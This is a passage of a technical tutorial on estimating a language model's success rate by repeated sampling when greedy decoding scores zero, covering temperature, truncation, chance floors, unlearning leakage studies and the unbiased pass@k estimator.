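# Estimating latent capability by repeated sampling when greedy accuracy is zero

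## What a score of zero under greedy decoding leaves open

A large language model is a neural network that computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next piece is. It generates text by adding one piece and then computing the probabilities again. A separate rule determines which piece to add. The simplest rule, greedy decoding (also called argmax decoding), always takes the most probable piece, so a given prompt always produces the same answer. Many tests of language models use this rule because the results are easy to reproduce. The other common rule, sampling, draws a piece at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a different answer each time.

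A model may fail every question on a test under greedy decoding and still answer some of them correctly in one sampled attempt out of ten, or out of a thousand. An evaluator can estimate that rate by repeated sampling, which means putting the same question to the model many times and counting the correct answers.

### From a prompt to an answer

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a model's vocabulary holds some tens of thousands of them. For a given prompt the network computes one number per token, its logit, and a function with the name softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

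P(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For example, in a vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 0.92, 0.41 and 0 become probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Since an exponential is never zero, every token has a nonzero probability, even if it would be an absurd continuation.

The probability of a complete answer is the product of its token probabilities, each computed from the prompt plus the tokens already written. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, pictures the draw at each step as a dart that lands at random on a line of length 1, where each token owns a stretch as long as its probability. Greedy decoding throws no dart and takes the longest stretch. Sampling throws one per token, and a run of such throws produces each complete answer exactly as often as the product of its token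 probabilities implies. Greedy decoding offers no such guarantee about complete answers. (In practice people often reshape the line before the throw, with a temperature setting or by removing the less probable tokens, and both change the odds.)

For a fixed question and fixed decoding settings, the success rate, p, is the probability that a single sampled answer is correct. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), a study of how reinforcement learning affects the range of problems a model can solve, defines p as the expected value of a score that is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. This equals the total probability of all the complete answers that a checker would accept, whatever their wording. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) treats repeated queries as tosses of a coin that lands on the correct side with probability p. The tosses are independent because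 every attempt starts afresh from the same prompt.

Greedy accuracy (also called argmax accuracy) is the share of a test's questions that greedy decoding answers correctly. For a single question it can only be 0 or 1. Research on whether models reproduce passages from their training data shows how this differs from sampling. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines success under greedy decoding as an exact match with the passage. Under sampling, the model has a probability of producing the passage, and the passage counts as extractable once that probability reaches a threshold. Earlier work that the paper draws on set the threshold at 0.001, which the paper describes as very conservative.

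A latent capability is an ability that does not show in a model's greedy answers, but that shows in its sampled answers more often than guessing would produce, or that further means such as training can bring out. The definition has to include the comparison with guessing because every token keeps some probability under plain sampling. Any answer short enough to fit in the output therefore has a success rate p above zero, even if the model could only reach it by luck. The test is whether p is above the chance floor, the success rate of a model that lacks the ability and can only guess.

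### A two-step example

Suppose an answer consists of two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.3, or some other token with probability 0.2. The correct answer starts with B, and after B the correct second token has probability 0.9. After A, the second token is one of five equally likely tokens, all wrong.

| First token | Probability | What follows | Complete answers |
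|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | five wrong endings, 0.2 each | five wrong answers at 0.10 each |
| B | 0.3 | correct ending 0.9, wrong ending 0.1 | correct answer at 0.27, wrong answer at 0.03 |
| Any other | 0.2 | wrong endings only | wrong answers, 0.20 in total |

Greedy decoding always takes A, which has the largest first-step probability (0.5), and every continuation of A is wrong, so repeating the greedy run never produces a correct answer. Sampling takes B with probability 0.3 and then finishes correctly with probability 0.9, so p = 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The model therefore answers this question correctly in more than a quarter of sampled attempts, despite its greedy score of zero.

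The correct answer is also the most probable complete answer, at 0.27 against 0.10 for each of the answers that begin with A. (Any other answer has a probability of at most 0.2, the total that remains.) Greedy decoding misses it because it chooses A from the first step's probabilities alone, without considering how improbable each continuation of A is. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) makes the same point with a four-token sequence in which a less probable second token leads to a more probable whole. For this reason, *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of decoding methods, classifies greedy decoding as only an approximate search for the most probable sequence.

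Something close to this happens in real models. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) studied unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. One question asked the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, and the model was supposed to have forgotten the answer, £45.50. The study sampled 500 answers per question and examined the ones that leaked. After the pound sign, the digit 4 had an average probability of only 0.18, but once the model had produced it, the later tokens of the price had probabilities of roughly 0.64 to 0.86. So the obstacle was one unlikely token near the start. The averages for this question come from only two leaking answers, so the exact values deserve little weight.

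### How much a zero allows

A greedy score on one question shows only whether choosing the most probable token at each step leads to a correct answer. If the checker accepts only one exact string, a greedy failure means that p, the probability that a sampled answer is correct, is at most 0.5. This is because, where the correct string first differs from the greedy one, its token is at most as probable as the greedy token, and the two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. If the checker accepts many wordings, this limit no longer holds. For example, suppose one first token has probability 0.02 and leads to a wrong answer, while 98 other tokens have probability 0.01 each and lead to correct ones. Greedy decoding then fails even though p is 0.98.

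A greedy success is an equally poor guide to the success rate under sampling. If a correct answer has ten tokens, each the most probable at its step with probability 0.45, and no other wording counts, greedy decoding always produces it, but sampling does so with probability 0.45¹⁰, about once in 2,900 attempts. Aboulalaâ uses this kind of calculation to explain why a random draw almost never follows the greedy path. A question with a higher greedy score can therefore have a lower success rate under sampling.

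Sampling can still be less accurate than greedy decoding. On *NovelAPIBench* (2026), which tests whether code models can use unfamiliar programming interfaces, sampled programs passed less often than greedy ones. A wrong greedy answer can also be more probable than a correct one. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) compared probabilities on a puzzle about trains and found that each model's greedy answer was more probable than the reference solution. This rules out the two-step pattern, but only for one wording of the solution to one puzzle. It also doesn't determine p, since a correct answer can be less probable than the greedy one and still appear regularly in samples.

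Averages over a whole test can hide all of this. *AGPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for reasoning models, treats the average success rate of single samples as roughly equal to greedy accuracy. In one set of results from Reisizadeh and colleagues, this holds on average but is badly wrong for individual questions. They asked a model 400 questions about fictitious authors whose details it should have forgotten. Greedy decoding leaked the answer to 19% of the questions, and the average leak rate under sampling was 20.5%. Sampling raised the rate from 0 to 10.7% on the questions where greedy decoding had leaked nothing and lowered it from 100% to 62.4% on the rest, so the two changes nearly cancelled in the average.

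### Twelve correct answers in ten thousand

In the two-step example, we can calculate p because the table lists every probability. Nobody can make such a table for a real question. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) point out in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* that as answers get longer, the number of possible answers soon exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. In practice, we learn about the distribution by sampling from it.

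The discussion from here on uses an invented example. Researchers have trained a model on some task and test it on one question, which it gets wrong under greedy decoding. They sample 10,000 answers from the model and find 12 correct. They then sample 10,000 answers in the same way from a control model that did not receive the training said to have instilled the ability, and find 3 correct.

The natural estimate of the success rate is 12/10,000 = 0.0012, or one correct answer in about 830 attempts. Whether that rate is negligible depends on the number of attempts. It is negligible for a user who asks once, but not for someone who can ask thousands of times and recognise a correct answer.

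Twelve correct answers is a small count, and a second batch of 10,000 samples from the same model could easily contain 8 or 17. The control's count of 3 is even less reliable, and a count of 0 would not have shown that its rate was zero.

Finally, some of the twelve may be guesses. The control, which never had the training, has an estimated rate of 0.0003, a quarter of the trained model's. In the unlearning experiments, Reisizadeh and colleagues asked which bus route would replace route 666 to Hel in Poland. Several models that had supposedly lost the answer, 669, produced it within 64 samples, but so did the model retrained without the relevant news articles. A number close to 666 is a fair guess, and without the retrained model for comparison, a reader would have assumed that every model that answered 669 remembered it.

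### Who needs the rate

Evaluators who test for dangerous abilities need to estimate latent capability because underestimating a model is their more serious error. A model that fails a test of weapons knowledge under greedy decoding may still be able to produce the answer. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, aims to test models at the upper limit of their abilities to avoid underestimating them, according to its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires much the same of its signatories. The paper also lists tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics that allow five attempts per question. If a model's success rate were 0.0012, all five attempts would almost always fail,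 but a million attempts would yield about 1,200 correct answers. Deployed models would receive enough attempts to produce such answers, since providers serve hundreds of millions of users a day, as Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*.

Researchers who check whether unlearning has worked hope for a greedy score of zero, so they risk stopping their tests too early when they get one. Scholten and colleagues examined a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The knowledge seemed to be gone under greedy decoding, but sampling still produced correct answers. For 38% of the questions, the upper confidence bound on the leak rate exceeded 10%, though the true rates may be well below that bound.

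This question has practical consequences for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Usually, the model samples a group of answers to each problem, a checker scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the model towards the better ones. If every answer in the group fails, there is no better one to shift towards. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account, describes a run whose reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps for this reason. At p = 0.0012, about one in a hundred groups of eight answers would contain a success, which would give the algorithm something to learn from but require many samples. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that four training methods failed on a path-finding task that the starting model never solved in its samples, but succeeded on an easier version that it initially solved about 20% of the time. The two versions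 differ in difficulty as well as in starting rate, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the rate.

The success rate alone also doesn't show whether a task is learnable. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two checkpoints (saved intermediate states) of the OLMo language model that both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic. After the same reinforcement learning, the best run from one reached 8.5%, and the best run from the other reached 55%.

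## How sampling at temperature reaches answers that greedy decoding misses

Unlike greedy decoding, sampling has several settings that an evaluator has to choose before estimating a success rate. With the same model and question, the correct answer can appear hundreds of times as often under one setting as under another, and some settings make it impossible.

### How temperature changes the odds

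Temperature is a number, T, that flattens or sharpens the next-token probabilities before the draw. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and divides by the new total, so that the results add up to 1 again:

P_T(v) = P(v)^(1/T) / Σ_u P(u)^(1/T)

*Sample Smart, Not Hard* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives the equivalent rule for logits, which is to divide each one by T before applying softmax. At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. Below 1, the exponent 1/T exceeds 1 and shrinks small probabilities much more than large ones. Above 1, small probabilities grow at the expense of large ones. As T approaches 0, the most probable token gets nearly all the probability, so people often write greedy decoding as T = 0.

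Suppose an answer depends on a single token. One wrong token has probability 0.90, and ten other tokens, one of which is correct, have probability 0.01 each. Greedy decoding picks the wrong token every time. At T = 2, the sampler takes the square root of each probability, giving about 0.949 for the most likely token and 0.1 for each of the others. Dividing by the total, 1.949, gives the correct token a probability of about 0.051. At T = 0.5, the sampler squares the probabilities instead, and the correct token's probability falls to 0.0001/0.811, or about 0.00012.

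| Temperature | Wrong token | Correct token | Average number of draws per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9988 | 0.00012 | 8,110 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.487 | 0.051 | 19 |

With only eleven tokens, a higher T always helps, because the correct token's probability keeps rising towards 1/11. A real vocabulary also has a long tail of absurd tokens. Suppose we add 50,000 of them, each with a probability of one in a billion at T = 1, for a negligible total of 0.00005. The correct token's probability then rises to about 0.032 at T = 1.5 but falls to 0.028 at T = 2 and 0.004 at T = 3, where the absurd tokens make up 94% of the draws.

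### What each temperature measures

Sampling at T = 1 without truncation draws from the distribution the network computes, so the success rate depends only on the model, the prompt and the checker. In the example, the same model's success rate is five times as high at T = 2, but that rate also depends on how the temperature flattens the distribution.

Which success rate an evaluator should measure depends on the purpose. To find out what users of a product will see, the evaluator should sample at the product's settings. To find out whether a determined attacker could extract an answer, the evaluator may want to raise the temperature. But a higher temperature can also make lucky guesses more common in a model that knows nothing about the question, so evaluators should compare a count at T = 2 with a control's count at T = 2. In the running example, all the answers come from sampling at T =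 1 with no truncation, so the counts of 12 and 3 reflect the two models' own distributions.

### Zeros that truncation creates

Many applications never sample from the whole vocabulary. In truncated sampling, the sampler first removes the less probable tokens and then scales up the rest so that they add up to 1. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold. (The p in the name is this threshold and has nothing to do with the success rate p.)

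With top-p at 0.9, the wrong token in the example reaches the threshold by itself. The sampler removes the other ten, so the wrong token has probability 1 and the correct token exactly 0. No number of samples can then find the correct answer. An evaluator who drew a million samples would see a million failures and conclude that the success rate was at most a few in a million, when the model's own rate is one in a hundred. (Some definitions require the total to exceed the threshold, in which case one of the ten tied tokens would survive. A threshold of 0.89 removes all ten on either definition.)

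The order of temperature scaling and top-p truncation also matters. If the sampler applies T = 2 first, the wrong token's probability falls to 0.487, and top-p at 0.9 keeps nine of the ten other tokens. If it truncates first, it removes the correct token, and no temperature can restore it.

Reisizadeh and colleagues found a similar effect in their unlearned models. At T = 1 with top-p at 0.2, the chance of a leak stayed almost constant as the number of samples per question grew from 1 to 128. With top-p at 1, which truncates nothing, the chance rose clearly with the number of samples, even at a temperature of 0.2. When one model was asked to name a fictional author born in Tel Aviv, the most revealing of 128 answers gave a wrong name under strong truncation, but without truncation the model gave the right one, Moshe Ben-David.

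Truncation often improves typical answers, so developers have good reason to use it. Li and colleagues tested a small Qwen2.5 model on school mathematics by taking the most common answer among 32 samples. That answer was correct for 38.6% of the questions under plain sampling and for 46.7% when the sampler dropped every token with a probability below 0.05. But the same cutoff would delete the correct token in the example above. Truncation can also raise a success rate if the correct tokens survive and gain probability from the rescaling, so the rate with truncation isn't a safe lower bound on the rate without it.

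### Why no single temperature is best

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how the success rate on each question changes with temperature. They tested four models on programming problems, mathematics and multiple-choice puzzles about what people believe other people believe, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2. For nearly every question, the success rate either started at 1 and fell as temperature rose, if the greedy answer was correct, or started at 0, rose to a single peak and then declined, if it was wrong.

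The temperature at which the success rate peaked varied between questions. Some fairly easy questions needed only a little randomness to avoid a wrong greedy answer, so their best temperature was close to zero. Orly and colleagues measure difficulty by the number of samples needed for a 63% chance of at least one success, which is −1/ln(1 − p), where p is the success rate per sample at the best temperature. The average best temperature changed with difficulty. Harder questions also had a narrower range of temperatures that gave at least half the peak rate, although the range shrank only slowly. The model would succeed only about twice in 1,500 attempts at a question as hard as the one in the running example, so the curves for the hardest questions are the least certain.

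Jeong (2026), in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, derives a formula that helps explain the peak. It treats temperature as acting on complete answers, where each answer has a fixed score and a probability proportional to exp(score/T). Then:

d ln p / dT = (average score of all sampled answers − average score of the correct ones) / T²

Raising the temperature T therefore makes correct answers more likely as long as they score below the average sampled answer. As T rises, lower-scoring answers become more common and the average falls, until it equals the score of the correct answers. Raising T further makes correct answers less likely. Real samplers apply temperature token by token, and a similar but more complicated formula holds for them.

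The best temperature can also depend on k, the number of attempts allowed, but only for a set of questions. For a single question, whatever raises the success rate of one attempt also raises the chance of at least one success in k attempts, so the same T is best for every k. In one of Jeong's examples, half the questions are easy, with a success rate of 0.60 − 0.30T, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.25 + 0.15T, for temperatures between 0 and 1. With one attempt, T = 0 is best, because raising T lowers the success rate on easy questions twice as much as it raises the rate on hard ones. With ten attempts, the model will almost certainly solve the easy questions anyway, so improving the rate on hard ones matters more, and the best T is about 0.67.

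This matches results from Codex, an early code model from OpenAI. For one version, the best temperature was about 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. But the best temperature doesn't have to rise with k. Jeong also constructs a test on which it falls from 1 towards 0.42 as k grows. Most of the questions on that test benefit so much from a higher temperature that T = 1 is best for one attempt. But the questions that were easy at lower temperatures are the hard ones at T = 1, and they have more influence on the best temperature as k grows, which lowers it.

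An evaluator who doesn't know the best temperature can spread the samples over several. Orly and colleagues calculated that the ideal mixture beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of k, but by much less when they tuned the single temperature for each k. Mixing is a reasonable way to search for a rare answer, but the pooled count doesn't estimate the success rate at any one temperature, so evaluators should keep a separate count for each.

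### Why long answers suffer at high temperatures

Raising the temperature helps at the step where the model needs an improbable token and hurts at all the others. To extend the earlier example, suppose the correct token is only the start of the answer. At each later step, the right token has probability 0.99, and ten wrong tokens, any of which ruins the answer, share the remaining 0.01 equally. At T = 2, the right token's probability falls to about 0.76 at every one of these later steps.

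| Tokens after the deciding one | Success rate at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00012 | 0.010 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.00012 | 0.0090 | 0.0032 |
| 200 | 0.00012 | 0.0013 | below 10⁻²⁵ |

T = 2 is the best of these three temperatures for a one-token answer, but it almost never produces a correct 201-token answer. Real answers tolerate more randomness than this, since many steps have several acceptable tokens and a model can sometimes recover from a mistake, but high temperatures still hurt long answers more than short ones. Li and colleagues found that answers with more tokens sampled at a probability below 0.1 were less accurate. Harder questions probably also lead to more such tokens, so the randomness may not explain all of the decline.

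In a comparison of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's token rankings with reference texts, top-ranked tokens with a probability above 0.8 matched the reference 90.7% of the time, while the second-ranked tokens at those positions matched only 3.9% of the time. A higher temperature makes the model more likely to draw the second-ranked token instead of the top-ranked one at hundreds of steps in a long answer.

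### Rare successes in small models

By 2023, researchers had noticed that some abilities seemed to appear suddenly once language models reached a certain size. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) suspected that smaller models already succeeded occasionally, but too rarely for ordinary tests to detect. In a pilot experiment, they tested four small models on naming films from rows of emojis and working out dates, two tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. They compared 1, 100 and 10,000 random samples per question with beam search, a relative of greedy decoding that pursues several partial answers at once. A question counted as passed if any sampled answer was correct. With enough samples, the models passed most of the questions.

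For the main experiments, they trained their own models, with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, and introduced a procedure called PassUntil. The evaluator samples until r answers are correct, usually 1 or 2, and estimates the success rate as r divided by the number of samples drawn. A later section covers the statistical consequences of stopping at a success. To prevent endless sampling, they set a limit of 10,000 samples per programming problem and 100,000 per question on the other tasks. The procedure detected success rates on the order of 10⁻⁵.

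In repeated sampling on one programming problem, the three smallest models never succeeded, but three larger models sometimes did. Their estimated success rates were 0.000625 at 0.5 billion parameters, 0.001875 at 0.9 billion and 0.008125 at 1.5 billion. All three rates are multiples of 1/1,600, so the lowest may represent a single success. An ordinary test with one attempt per problem would probably have recorded a failure for all of these models.

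Hu and colleagues then used the small rates to predict larger ones. They assumed that a model with N parameters succeeds with probability exp(−cN^(−α)), where c and α are constants. This form follows if the loss on each token of the answer shrinks as a power of N. They fitted the curve to the smaller models separately for each question, also using the loss on reference answers where there were too few successes. They then predicted the results of the largest model. On programming problems, the prediction for one series of models was 5.987% and the actual rate was 5.990%. The prediction for film titles was less accurate, at 0.31% when the actual rate was 0.26%.

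The PassUntil paper assumed, without measuring it, that random guessing would never succeed on its tasks, and it limited PassUntil to tasks where that should be true. It did remove some questions that a model could pass by accident. The checker searched the output for the film's title, so almost any English text would pass if the film was called "It", and small and large models passed such questions about equally often. Success rates on the remaining tasks mostly rose steadily with model size, which guessing alone would not easily explain. Still, a date question has a limited number of plausible answers, and 10,000 guesses would probably include the right one. The paper also doesn't give the sampling temperature, so we can't tell whether its success rates reflect the models' unmodified output distributions.

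On three of eight tasks that asked models to pick up an unusual pattern from examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!, one or two of the smallest models had no success even in 100,000 attempts per question.

### Answers that unlearning should have removed

Reisizadeh and colleagues had something closer to a measured floor. Their test on invented authors included a model that had never seen the facts in question, which they call Retrain. They drew 200 answers to each question and used a classifier to judge whether an answer conveyed the fact. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. Since each answer here scores either 0 or 1, this is the chance that at least one of the k answers leaks, averaged over the questions. The results at T = 1 without truncation were:

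| Model | 1 sample | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Unlearned with the NPO method | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| Unlearned with the BLUR-NPO method | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| Retrain, which never saw the facts | 0.169 | 0.622 |

The paper presents leakage at large k as evidence that unlearning has failed, but does not use the Retrain row as a floor. The Retrain model has no knowledge of these authors, yet it leaks the answer to an average question 62% of the time if it has 128 attempts. Some of the questions ask for things like an author's genre, and 128 guesses will often include the right one. The NPO model exceeds the floor by about 0.12, which suggests that some knowledge survived. The BLUR-NPO model is below the floor, so its 0.552 gives no sign of surviving knowledge on average, although it could still remember particular facts.

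The Retrain model also shows that a gap between greedy decoding and sampling is weak evidence of hidden knowledge by itself. The model had no hidden knowledge to uncover, but it revealed the answer in 16.8% of its sampled responses, compared with 8.3% of its greedy ones.

A score can also be suspiciously low. The best version of the team's unlearning method, RULE, reduced leak@128 to 0.041. A model that didn't know the facts would guess right far more often, so the training has probably steered this one away from the true answers.

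The main results table has no Retrain row for questions about news articles, which makes high leak rates there harder to interpret. The baseline leak rate was probably not zero, since the retrained model got the bus route right and also correctly answered "100 gigabytes" when asked how much data a hacking group had stolen from a Russian weapons maker.

### One correct answer in fifty

If sampling reveals real but weak knowledge, a model should learn those facts more quickly than others. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, tested this with codes from two medical and biological catalogues. For example, HP:0001251 is the Human Phenotype Ontology's code for ataxia (poor coordination of movement). They called a fact latent if at least one of 50 answers sampled at T = 1 contained the right code.

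Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the right code for only 22 of 800 terms from this catalogue under greedy decoding. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi then trained it on all 800 and checked its greedy answers after each of 20 passes through the data. By the end, it had learned 98.4% of the latent facts and 69.7% of the others, according to the results section (the figures in the discussion section are 100% and 60%). It took 2.9 passes on average to learn the latent facts and 11.4 to learn the others. It was quickest, at 1.0 pass, to learn facts it had got right in at least 10% of its samples.

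Common codes are easier both to produce by sampling and to learn, so the two could be correlated even if latent knowledge made no difference. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi adjusted for how often the terms and codes appear in the biomedical literature. After this adjustment, the model was still about 2.7 times as likely to acquire a latent fact as a non-latent one at any given stage of training (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.7). That figure is an average over the training run, as the advantage changed over time.

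In a second experiment, they trained the model on 400 Gene Ontology terms and tested it on terms it had not seen in training. Of 379 unseen terms that it initially got wrong, it later got 22 right, mostly ones for which it had latent knowledge. The adjusted ratio was 13.7, but with so few successes the confidence interval runs from 4.4 to 42.6.

This study has no measured chance floor and no control model. A rough calculation suggests that few of the correct answers were lucky guesses. The Gene Ontology has 39,354 terms, so a model that picked codes at random, with 50 attempts at each of the 379 terms tested, would be expected to find the right code for about 0.5 terms. The study found latent knowledge for 40 terms. A real model would favour common codes, so the true floor could be higher, but it would have to be about 80 times higher to account for all 40.

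The larger weakness is that 50 samples are too few to detect small success rates. For a fact with a success rate of 0.0012, all 50 samples would fail 94% of the time, and the fact would go into the group without latent knowledge. The paper also doesn't mention whether the sampler truncated the distribution. If it did, some facts may have had no chance of appearing.

### Settings that a report must state

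A success rate means little without the conditions that produced it. Readers need to know:

- the exact model version and the full prompt, including any instructions or worked examples that precede the question;
- the temperature, and the count at every temperature tried, since reporting only the highest count would exaggerate the success rate;
- the top-p, top-k and any other truncation settings, even if they were off, and whether truncation came before or after temperature (some software truncates by default);
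- the maximum answer length, because a limit that cuts off long answers can also create false zeros;
- the number of samples and the rule for when to stop;
- how the checker decided that an answer was correct;
- the greedy result for the same prompt, and the control model's count under the same settings.

In the running example, the evaluators could report the greedy result and the two counts. They could add that they set the number of samples in advance, sampled at T = 1 with top-p at 1 and top-k off, and used the same prompt, length limit and checker for both models.

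## Pass@k: the chance of at least one success in k samples

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Someone who can make many attempts and recognise a correct answer needs to know this probability, because a success rate describes only a single attempt.

### From one attempt to k attempts

Each attempt at a question fails with probability 1 − p. The attempts are independent, so all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case there is at least one success:

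pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

When k = 1, pass@k equals p. As long as k × p is small, pass@k is close to k × p, so doubling the attempts roughly doubles the chance of success. If p in the running example were exactly 0.0012, ten attempts would succeed with probability 0.012, a hundred with probability 0.113 and a thousand with probability 0.699. It would take 578 attempts to reach an even chance and 2,495 to reach 95%.

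The formula fails if the attempts influence one another, for example if the model can see its earlier answers. Independence is a good approximation for attempts that start separately. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) measured the dependence between attempts at the same problem and found it close to zero.

A similar-looking measure, pass^k, is the probability that all k attempts succeed, or p^k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) uses it to measure how consistently a system succeeds.

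### Estimating pass@k from n samples

Evaluators have to estimate pass@k from samples. They could draw k answers and see whether any is correct, but for one question this gives only a 0 or a 1, and the result may change on the next run. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced Codex, proposed drawing a larger number of answers, n, counting the correct ones, c, and computing:

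estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The numerator counts the choices that contain only wrong answers, and the denominator counts all choices. The fraction is therefore the probability that k answers drawn from the n without replacement are all wrong.

For example, suppose 2 of 200 answers are correct and k = 100. A random batch of 100 leaves out one correct answer with probability 100/200 and, if it does, leaves out the other with probability 99/199. The probability of missing both is therefore 100/200 × 99/199 ≈ 0.249, so the estimate of pass@100 is 0.751.

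If only one of the n samples is correct, the pass@k estimate is k/n, the probability that a random batch of k of them contains it. For example, one success in 200 samples gives an estimated pass@100 of 0.5.

### Why the estimator is right on average

The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value. Any k of the n answers, chosen before looking at the results, are independent draws from the model, so they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The fraction in the estimator is the share of all such choices in which every answer fails, so its expected value is also (1 − p)^k. The choices overlap heavily, but the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values even when the items are dependent.

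Chen and colleagues prove the same result by algebra. The count c follows a binomial distribution, so it equals i with probability C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i). Multiplying out the factorials shows that C(n − i, k) × C(n, i) / C(n, k) = C(n − k, i), and therefore:

E[C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)] = Σ_i C(n − k, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i) = (1 − p)^k × Σ_i C(n − k, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−k−i) = (1 − p)^k

The sums run from i = 0 to n − k. The last adds all the probabilities of a binomial distribution with n − k trials, so it equals 1.

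### Why the plug-in formula is too low

Putting the observed rate c/n into the original formula gives a simpler estimate, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, but it tends to be too low. For 2 correct answers in 200, this plug-in estimate of pass@100 is 1 − 0.99^100 = 0.634. It is equivalent to drawing k answers from the n with replacement, so the same wrong answer can appear several times in a batch and take places that correct answers might have filled.

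The plug-in formula is too low on average because the curve 1 − (1 − x)^k flattens as x grows. An observed rate above p therefore raises the result by less than a rate equally far below p lowers it. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) derive the bias in *Few Trials, Many Metrics* from Jensen's inequality, the general form of this result for curves that bend downwards.

The size of the bias is easy to work out for a question with p = 0.01, whose true pass@100 is 0.634. With 200 samples, the possible results are:

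| Correct answers in 200 | Probability of this count | Unbiased estimate | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.134 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.271 | 0.500 | 0.394 |
| 2 | 0.272 | 0.751 | 0.634 |
| 3 | 0.181 | 0.877 | 0.779 |
| 4 | 0.090 | 0.939 | 0.867 |
| 5 or more | 0.052 | 0.976 (average) | 0.932 (average) |
| Average over all counts | | 0.634 | 0.547 |

When the count is exactly 2, the plug-in estimate is correct and the unbiased one is too high. An unbiased estimator is correct on average across runs, not necessarily in each run. The unbiased estimates for counts of 2 and above are too high by just enough to offset the low ones for counts of 0 and 1. The plug-in estimates are never high enough to do this, so their average is too low.

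The bias shrinks as n grows, so a model can seem better just because an evaluator drew more samples. Chen and colleagues found that a gap remained even when n was more than five times k. In the running example, with 12 correct answers in 10,000 samples, the unbiased estimate of pass@1,000 is 0.718 and the plug-in estimate is 0.699.

Both estimators are noisy for a single question. For the case in the table, the unbiased estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.30. It would be 0.48 with n = 100, the minimum for estimating pass@100, and about 0.12 with n = 1,000. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) therefore lists a large n relative to k among the formula's assumptions. It also warns against using n for the number of test cases that one program faces instead of the number of separate programs.

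### The false zero

If c = 0, every choice of k answers contains only failures, so the estimate is exactly 0 for every k up to n. The true rate may still be above zero, but as Milletarì and Kundu point out, the usual standard error doesn't reflect this, because it is also zero when c = 0.

With a success rate of 0.0012, 200 samples contain no correct answer 79% of the time. The estimated pass@100 is then 0, although the true value is 0.113. In the other 21% of cases, at least one sample is correct and the estimate is at least 0.5. The estimates average 0.113, but no single experiment of this size can produce one close to that value. An upper confidence bound, such as the Clopper-Pearson bound in the next section, shows how high the success rate could be and still be consistent with zero correct samples.

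The estimator is also undefined for k above n. To estimate pass@1,000,000 from 10,000 samples, an evaluator needs a separate method that makes some assumption about p.

### Computing it without overflow

The numbers C(n, k) are enormous. C(200, 100) is about 9 × 10^58, and C(10,000, 5,000) has more than 3,000 digits, while ordinary floating-point numbers stop at about 10^308. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by cancelling the factorials first, which leaves a product of c factors:

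C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = (1 − k/(n − c + 1)) × (1 − k/(n − c + 2)) × … × (1 − k/n)

Every factor is between 0 and 1, so nothing can overflow. For 2 correct answers in 200, the product is (1 − 100/199) × (1 − 100/200) = 0.249, as before. If fewer than k answers are wrong, every batch of k contains a correct one, and the program returns 1 without computing the product.

### Averaging over questions

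For a test with many questions, evaluators compute pass@k for each question and then take the mean. The order matters a great deal when the questions differ in difficulty.

HumanEval, the test that Chen and colleagues wrote for Codex, contains 164 programming problems. The paper shows three of them, on which the model's success rates were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The easiest asks for a function that adds 1 to each number in a list, and the hardest for one that reverses a scrambling of a string. If these rates are exact, the formula gives:

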